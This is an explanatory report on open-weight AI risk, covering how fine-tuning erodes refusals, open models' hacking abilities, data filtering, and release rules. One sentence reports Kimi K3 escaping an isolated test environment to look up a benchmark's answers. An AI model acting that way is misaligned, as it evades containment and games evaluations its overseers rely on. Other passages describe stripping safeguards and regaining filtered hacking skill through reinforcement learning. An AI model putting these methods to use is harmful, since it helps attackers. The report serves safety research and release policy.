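The assumed attacker has a seven-figure budget, far more than the small teams that train agents for a few thousand dollars. Even $1 million is 500 times the headline cost of SERA, though just under $10 million is only about a third of what Cursor probably spent on Composer 2.

Companies that spend this much usually have legitimate aims, but one could still help an attacker unintentionally. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the weights. An attacker could build on that model and pay only for the last step. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case.

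The attacker might also find better methods. Wallace and colleagues list several that they did not pursue fully, including more varied training data, specialised security software, and systems of several agents that divide the work. Their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try putting back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.

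Test scores are an uncertain guide to real harm. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. A model can answer them well without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, which also requires materials, equipment and manual skill. A model with a low score might still help with the one step on which a particular attacker is stuck. A better test would measure how much further people get with the model than without it, but such studies are slower and more expensive, and OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss compared only scores.

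### How far open models have moved since

By mid-2026, open-weight models had clearly passed the 2025 comparison points in general ability and hacking. The best evidence comes from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese model released in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Two of CAISI's tests also appear in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, which allows a rough comparison:

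| Test | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | o3 (2025) | GLM-5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 80.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 62.4% | 69.1% | 75.3% |

OpenAI and CAISI ran the tests differently. CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', so GLM-5.2's lead on that test may be larger than it looks.

The change is easiest to see in simulated attacks on computer networks. UK AISI built one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 2025, neither o3 nor the altered gpt-oss completed any of OpenAI's five simulated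 networks unaided, and OpenAI rated four of those as easy.

The best closed models remain well ahead of Kimi K3:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Score on writing attacks for known browser flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | higher; they gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, Kimi K3 in none |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

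Open models are also catching up faster. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. They also cost less to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI cautions that the closed models released in April 2026 made unusually large advances, which open models may not match as quickly.

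Some of this progress came in small steps. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Eight months later, an open model from the company that makes Kimi could complete an entire simulated attack. If a developer applied OpenAI's marginal test now, with Kimi K3 as the baseline, it could release a model far better at hacking than gpt-oss and still conclude that the model had added little.

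There is less evidence on biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of them. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so its results cannot be compared with OpenAI's scores.

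Even so, open models may already have reached High in biology. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High there by July 2025, and CAISI rates GLM-5.2 on par overall with a model that OpenAI released five months later. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as in other areas, open models have already reached the fixed threshold in OpenAI's rule.

Neither institute repeated OpenAI's main step. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability. This may matter little for hacking, because fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss and the newer models rarely refused hacking tasks. In biology, removing refusals and adding web browsing made a large difference in 2025, so a test of the unmodified model could seriously underestimate what an attacker could do with a modified one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*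 (2026) recommends that developers test again whenever training methods or tool use change materially, but people unknown to the developer often make those changes to downloaded models.

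## Ordinary agent training that weakens refusals

OpenAI set out to make gpt-oss dangerous, but most teams that train agents only want the agent to do its job better. Their training can still make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests, even if every training task is harmless.

### Before and after training

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to use websites or to solve tasks by writing Python code. They also trained two closed models on the coding tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning for all five, with one pass through recorded demonstrations of ordinary tasks.

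The researchers then gave the models harmless and harmful tasks. The harmful web tasks included buying illegal goods and posting abuse, and came from WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites that the team built. The harmful coding tasks included deleting critical system files, and came from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec.

| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed |
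|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 23.8% → 61.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 27.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 15.2% → 2.6% | 43.4% → 66.1% |
| GLM-4 9B, coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 63.3% → 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 6.0% → 3.1% | 58.3% → 86.0% |
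| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 40.1% → 37.0% | 30.1% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 50.2% → 77.8% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Refusals fell in all five coding cases, but in the web cases only Llama refused less often, while GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often.

Much of the increase in harmful web tasks completed came from greater skill, not fewer refusals. The web test had 63 harmful tasks. Qwen refused 2 of them before training and 8 afterwards, yet the number it completed rose from 9 to 36. Before training, it had attempted nearly all of them and usually failed. Llama refused 15 fewer tasks after training but completed 24 more, so fewer refusals cannot account for all of its increase.

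The refusal figures for the web are also less certain than they look. The agents were instructed to try their best not to reject the user's demands, which probably lowered refusals both before and after training. The paper also reports a second set of results for the trained Llama web agent, in which it never refused and completed 76.2% of harmful tasks. WebDojo detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", a method that undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, according to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026). The completion figures avoid this last problem because WebDojo checks whether the purchase or post went through.

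### Why harmless examples have this effect

The demonstrations contained only tasks that someone had carried out, so the models never practised declining one. Hahm and colleagues found the change in the first few words of each answer. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probability to words that begin an action, such as a command to click a button, and an answer that starts this way is unlikely to become a refusal.

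Fine-tuned models that refuse less often still seem to recognise harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) built simple classifiers that use a chat model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. The classifiers still worked on every version when applied to activity at the end of the user's request, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests had drifted toward the pattern for harmless ones. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, so a remedy may only need to restore that connection.

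According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 harmless examples can be enough to substantially disrupt a chat model's refusals. The travel-planning agent learned from about 1,200 examples before its reinforcement learning, so even a brief round of imitation at that stage could weaken refusals.

An agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because good instructions for using a tool help with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents repeatedly revised their own stored task instructions and kept the revisions that worked best on harmless tasks. After 100 steps, their performance on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, but they also carried out more harmful requests.

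### Refusing less and pursuing harm

Hahm and colleagues' agents did what users told them, and the experiments give no sign that they sought out harm on their own. A model that refuses less is dangerous mainly when someone makes a harmful request. Training on harmful data can cause a different problem, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that reads images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions about everyday pictures. Another AI model rated the harmfulness of the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

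Ordinary agent training data contains nothing like this, so the study doesn't show what harmless training does. It is more relevant to teams that collect examples from users or the web without checking them all. The score still reached 39.1 when only 10% of the examples were harmful.

The study also suggests that a team should test a model with the kinds of input it will receive. The model scored 41.2 on text-only questions, far below its score on pictures. With the smallest LoRA (rank 8), it scored 1.2 on text and 39.1 on pictures, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all of the damage. Part of the gap may come from the two tests using different questions. Despite the title, neither test had the model use tools.

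### Whether reinforcement does less damage

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems disturbs a model's safety behaviour less than imitation learning does. It is unknown whether this holds for refusals in tool-using agents, because none of the studies described here trained the same agent both ways and compared its refusals.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge made the cleanest comparison of imitation and reinforcement in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They used each method to train four models of up to 8 billion parameters on the same mathematics and programming tasks. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, which gave 60 results for each method. Imitation shifted the results by an average of 4.96 points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement, and clearly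 changed 18 of the 60, compared with only 3. Imitation improved results about as often as it worsened them.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning but rose by 25 points after imitation training. However, the models trained by imitation came from other developers, who had used different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

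One likely reason, as with PivotRL, is that the model learns from its own text. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on several skills and two sets of safety questions, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Imitation also caused much less forgetting when the current model wrote new training examples before each pass through the data. A small team could generate examples this way, as long as its model already solves some of the tasks.

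Reinforcement preserves safety only if unsafe behaviour doesn't help the model earn its reward. Cho and colleagues analyse a form of reinforcement that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fully trained, the new model produces each type of answer with its original probability multiplied by a weight $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $g$ is the answer's chance of success and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s$ is the chance that an answer is safe, average safety changes by

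$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the original model's answers. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. That is plausible for mathematics, where a correct answer is no more dangerous than a wrong one. An agent may finish sooner by deleting files without checking them, which makes the covariance negative, and training then makes it less safe. The reward can also be harmful by design: some people remove refusals deliberately, and *Bait* (2026) reports that reinforcement does more damage than harmful examples when used this way.

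*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on agents. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. On ordinary harmful requests, the models' refusal scores stayed within a point of their original level, at about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama.

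The models were much less safe when they began a search before they could refuse. They then tended to make a series of harmful searches, and the safety score of their searches fell by up to about 69%. An ordinary refusal test would have missed this weakness. The researchers did not test other tools, such as code execution.

### What refusal tests leave unmeasured

A refusal test measures how a model responds to harmful requests, but an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate one. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files the user needs. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests with some hidden risk. All 19 scored poorly on safety because they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering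 information. Refusing would often have been wrong too, such as when the request was to send firefighters to a burning building.

Reinforcement learning can make this carelessness worse. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on harmless requests that occasionally involved a hidden hazard. The agents could avoid the harm by checking first, but each check slightly reduced their reward. The table shows how often two of the agents caused harm when a hazard was present. SafeTask is the researchers' own benchmark, and CAPE-Bench is one they adapted.

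| Model and test | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |

Hazards were present in only about one task in ten, so skipping the check usually paid off, and GRPO reinforced the habit.

Raising the penalty for harm barely helps, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose six of eight rollouts act at once and earn 1, one checks first and earns 0.9, and one causes a disaster and earns −1. Their advantages are +0.40, +0.25 and −2.64. If the disaster earns −8 instead, they become +0.38, +0.35 and −2.65. The disaster's advantage barely changes, and acting at once still has a higher advantage than checking first.

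Dong and colleagues' method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), gives exponentially more weight to the rollouts with the lowest rewards, so that a rare disaster has more influence on the update. TAP replaces one step of GRPO, and it kept task completion on SafeTask within about five points of GRPO's. A small team would find it harder to provide the environment than to make this change, since the environment needs realistic hazards and a program that recognises the harm. The table also shows that TAP left a great deal of harm on SafeTask.

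The problem arises only when checking lowers the agent's reward. Cursor penalized long work when it trained Composer, and other developers have similar reasons to want fast agents. A team that uses such a penalty should find out whether its agent has stopped checking, even if the agent still refuses every harmful request.

### Changing how the agent starts its answer

Hahm and colleagues' remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed piece of text to the start of every answer. The obvious choice, "I can't", made the Llama web agent refuse all the harmful tasks but cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING searches for a better opening:

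1. A language model such as GPT-4o writes five candidate openings.
2. The software tries each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks, then adds the success rate on the first group to the refusal rate on the second.
3. The best openings so far guide the next five candidates. After 20 rounds, the software keeps the opening with the highest total.

On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 points for coding agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. It worked less well for some agents, such as the Llama coding agent, which still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks, or 39.1% with a separate safety filter.

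A small team can use this remedy with little compute. In the web setting, the search tested each opening on 14 tasks, so trying 100 openings took about 1,400 short runs and no retraining. But the team has to control how each answer begins. If it publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave the opening out.

A related approach gives the agent an explicit way to refuse and has it consider safety before acting. In one test in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks as plain agents. With these additions, they behaved more safely but also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks.

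### Adding safety examples to the training

A team that publishes its model needs a remedy that is part of the weights. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They varied the mixture of demonstrations while keeping the number of training steps the same:

| Demonstrations used | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
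|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe handling of hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| The same, plus 81 refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |

The 81 refusals were only 3% of the 2,740 demonstrations in the full mixture, but they accounted for most of the gain in safety. They also lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 3.5 points. Replacing the examples of safe handling with more refusals lowered completion by another 6.5 points and barely changed the results on attacks.

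Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised task completion to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided fell only to 64.3%. Plaut found similar persistence with another training method, which uses pairs of better and worse attempts, where 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. But across all of Plaut's experiments, safer agents were less helpful.

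Kang and colleagues' test counts an attack as avoided even if the agent avoided it only by getting stuck. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, so a team has to read the two columns together.

A small team can realistically write 81 examples by hand, but the examples should match the agent's own work. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that safe behaviour is much harder to transfer to new tasks than the ability to do the tasks.

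Teams that train search agents by reinforcement learning can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model's internal activity during a search resembles its activity during harmful ones. Yang and colleagues found that this restored the original level of safety without extra training data and added 0.3% to the computation for each step. A team would need to run a copy of the original model alongside the training and know how to measure its internal activity.

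### Testing the finished agent

The computing cost of testing an agent before and after training is small. Running 500 test tasks on both versions of an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $5 at Tinker's November prices, if the tasks were as long as the mathematics rollouts in the earlier example. Most of the work is setting up an isolated environment, where harmful actions have no real effects, and grading the results. Hahm and colleagues ran their dangerous code in such an environment.

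The number of tasks also matters. With 63 tasks, the margin of error on a refusal rate near 50% is about 12 points in either direction, so the test can detect a large drop but not a modest decline. With 500 tasks, the margin is about 4 points.

The test set should include harmful requests that require tool use, legitimate requests with hidden hazards, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each task, the team should record whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or caused harm. Qwen's results on the web show why failures need their own category. A model that avoids harm only because it is incompetent will become dangerous as its skills improve.

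## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rules for releasing open weights

Further training can easily remove a model's refusals, so a developer may prefer to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. The company removed material on cyberattacks from part of the training and published the weights on 4 November.

From then on, Moonshot had no control over the copies. Any further check on misuse had to come from the website hosting the files, the cloud companies running them, the people modifying them, or the law that applies to users.

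### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once, including coding, 3D design and financial research. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model also got steadily better at exploiting software flaws.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the improvement to security text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both the text and the tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

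It then measured the effect on an internal test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to take control of the program and make it run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

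| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, which would have been 57 points without them.

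An attacker could also make up some of the difference by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would need five attempts to match the unfiltered model's results from three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more. But extra attempts are cheap for someone who has downloaded both the model and the program they want to attack.

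Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It also says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts to the model's hacking ability moved it from above DeepSeek's model to just below it, so the release added little risk by the marginal-risk reasoning that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

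The released model is still very good at ordinary work. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model also ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 real user sessions.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal

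A model that refuses a request usually still has the ability to carry it out, as gpt-oss did, so fine-tuning only has to change how the model begins its answer. Kimi K3's refusals were weak even before any tampering. TechInformed reports that in the joint British and American tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits.

Specialised knowledge consists of many separate facts, most of which appear in only a small share of the training documents. If a model was never trained on those documents, it has no such knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. An attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on enough of it to teach it the subject.

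Reinforcement learning is a poor way to fill such a gap because it can only strengthen successes that already occur. If a task depends on three facts and the model has a 5% chance of guessing each one, it will succeed about once in 8,000 attempts, and only about one in 1,000 groups of eight rollouts will contain a success to learn from.

### How long filtering survives further training

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

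The software first searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. The strictest filter discarded the rest, 8 or 9% of the documents. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

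The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They scored no better than chance on questions about the filtered-out material when the questions didn't list possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed topics by training them on 24,453 scientific documents. The training made two passes through the documents, or 305 million tokens in total. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred.

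Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, quickly stopped working under the same training. Filtering therefore suits the problem that Hahm and colleagues found, because training an agent on ordinary tasks cannot accidentally restore facts the model never learned.

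Restoring the knowledge takes more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the mathematics agent needed. Each used about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the token-counting method, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can afford this could afford to continue, but they expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made dataset, including its test questions, from a research project that had cost over $200,000. A dataset of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

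Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) and found that filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites their work as evidence that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing other safeguards. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as even O'Brien's models, so applying these results to it is a large extrapolation.

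A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. This is a serious weakness in an agent with web search, although a person could use the same search engine without the agent. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

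Filtering also seems to do little to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without any particular set of documents. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing texts about hacking might make such an escape harder, but would not necessarily make a model less likely to try.

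### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Writing an exploit mostly takes skills that every good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program keeps in memory, and running it repeatedly to see where it fails. If a developer removed all the text that teaches these skills, the model would no longer work as a coding agent. Moonshot's result supports this, since the model solved 81% of the tasks when trained without the security text and exercises.

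Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of the subject. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Moonshot also started filtering too late in training for O'Brien's results to apply directly. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text from the start, whereas Moonshot began with the already trained Kimi K3 and filtered only the text used after that. The weights therefore still contained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training.

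Lost hacking skill is also easier for a model to regain through practice than lost skill in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so an attacker can retrain the model with reinforcement learning without collecting any dangerous text. The released model already writes working exploits often enough for that training to reinforce them. In biology, the equivalent check may take weeks in a laboratory.

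Anyone with enough chips could attempt this, and Tinker offers paid training on the same model, although its rules ban malicious uses. In Moonshot's comparison, which used the company's own resources, the removed data made a difference of 9.5 points. The comparison does not show how much of that difference a smaller team could recover, or at what cost.

Filtering is therefore a promising safeguard for biology and a weak one for hacking. Moonshot's filtering slightly reduced what people can do with the model when they first download it.

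### What Chinese rules require of the developer

Moonshot is based in Beijing. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, deal with illegal content and act against users who break the law. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

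These duties cover Moonshot's own Kimi service in China. The rules set no separate conditions for publishing weights, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. If another company uses a downloaded copy to build a public service in China, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Someone who runs a copy abroad for users abroad has no duties under these rules.

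Newer draft export controls, which China published in October 2026, deal with hacking directly. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. Uploading weights to an American website could count as an export. It is unclear which models the rule would cover, because any strong coding model can find flaws. A broad reading could stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models openly, while a narrow one would cover specialised hacking tools but not Kimi K3.1 Pro.

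Chinese officials have also promoted open releases. Beijing's municipal government publicised Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. That makes a broad reading of the rules less likely, though security agencies may disagree.

Voluntary pledges add a little to the rules, but no regulator enforces them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to release any model they could not keep within those limits. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of them, but Moonshot was not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that include testing models for dangers and being more open about safety measures.

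Moonshot's statement about the frontier of cyber capability is the same kind of pledge, and the company can drop it at the next release. A developer can keep such a pledge only when it decides whether to publish the weights.

### What the licence asks of everyone else

Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The company's July licence for Kimi K3 gives a good idea of its approach. It gives anyone free permission to use, modify, share and sell the model, provided they obey the law and include Moonshot's copyright notice in copies. It contains no list of banned uses and does not require anyone to keep the model's safeguards.

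Its detailed conditions are about money:

- A company that sells access to the model or fine-tuning of it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months.
- Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3", under the same limits as in Kimi K2.5's licence.
- Neither condition applies to an organisation that uses the model only internally.

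The first condition is new. Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to a standard open-source licence.

A licence can include safety conditions, as Thinking Machines' policy for its Inkling models does. The developer could then sue a company that removed safeguards to build a weapon. But the developer would first have to find out, and a criminal group is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Safety terms are most useful against established businesses, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

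Moonshot also disclaims all liability for the model and what it produces. A clause like this normally binds only people who accept the licence, so the victim of an attack could still try to sue. But the victim would have to show that Moonshot was at fault, which is difficult if someone else modified the model and a third person used it for the attack.

### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Hugging Face bans malware and unlawful material, and it scans uploaded files for malicious code. The scan can detect a virus hidden in a file but not a language model's ability to write one. The platform also lets developers approve each person who asks to download a model, but Moonshot did not vet people who wanted Kimi K3. According to Interconnected, anyone with enough hardware could download and run it without dealing with the company.

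A platform can take a model down after complaints. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

Cloud companies have more influence over very large models, because few people can run one at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to 问舟. Just holding it in memory would take 18 H100 chips, which together would cost about $49 an hour to rent at October's price. Most users will therefore use it through a company that knows who is paying. If that company runs the model itself, rather than only renting out the chips, it can also check requests for signs of an attack.

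Moonshot's licence gives it some leverage over hosting companies. Nearly all cloud platforms that resell models exceed the revenue limit, according to Interconnected, so they need Moonshot's agreement. In August the company was negotiating revenue sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as reported in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). Contracts like these could also require hosts to watch for misuse or withdraw a version with a serious flaw. That would restore some of the control Moonshot gives up by publishing the weights, but only over customers who use those hosts.

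American rules for cloud companies would not cover everyone either. Huawei has announced that its AI chips support K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so Chinese data centres can offer the model without American hardware.

### After the download

People who modify a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, train it for new tasks and publish the result under another name. If they keep the copyright notice, users should be able to tell where the published copy came from. A company that offers the model only through its own product can do so without telling customers where the model came from, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2. European law exempts open models from some duties but can make people who modify a model responsible for their changes.

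Criminal law still bans users from breaking into computers, whatever tool they use. But enforcement becomes harder because a private copy has no outside operator whose records the police could request, so investigators have to trace the user from the attack itself.

Nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded its weights. Deleting the files from Hugging Face would only stop new downloads from that page. Moonshot can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and an attacker can keep whichever version works best. Users of ordinary software can also refuse updates, but they usually want security updates because those protect them. A safeguard against misuse protects other people, so the users it is meant to restrain have a reason to avoid it.

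The last chance to act is therefore before publication. Moonshot offered both models through its own service first and released the weights 11 or 12 days later. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 during this interval, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule on 27 July. Outsiders can use such an interval to test a model, but the developer still decides whether to delay the release after a bad result.

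### The case for open weights

Much of what is known about the safety of modified models comes from research on open weights. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's internal activity, retrain it and publish results that the developer dislikes. The studies that found harmless training weakened refusals relied mostly on open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could test filtering further. A company can give selected researchers similar access to a closed model, but it chooses the researchers and often what they may publish.

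Open weights also make it easier to compete with the largest AI companies, as Cursor did with Composer, and no rival can cut off access to the weights. Kimi K3 is less open in this respect because hosts above a revenue limit need Moonshot's permission, but this doesn't affect a small business that builds a product on the model.

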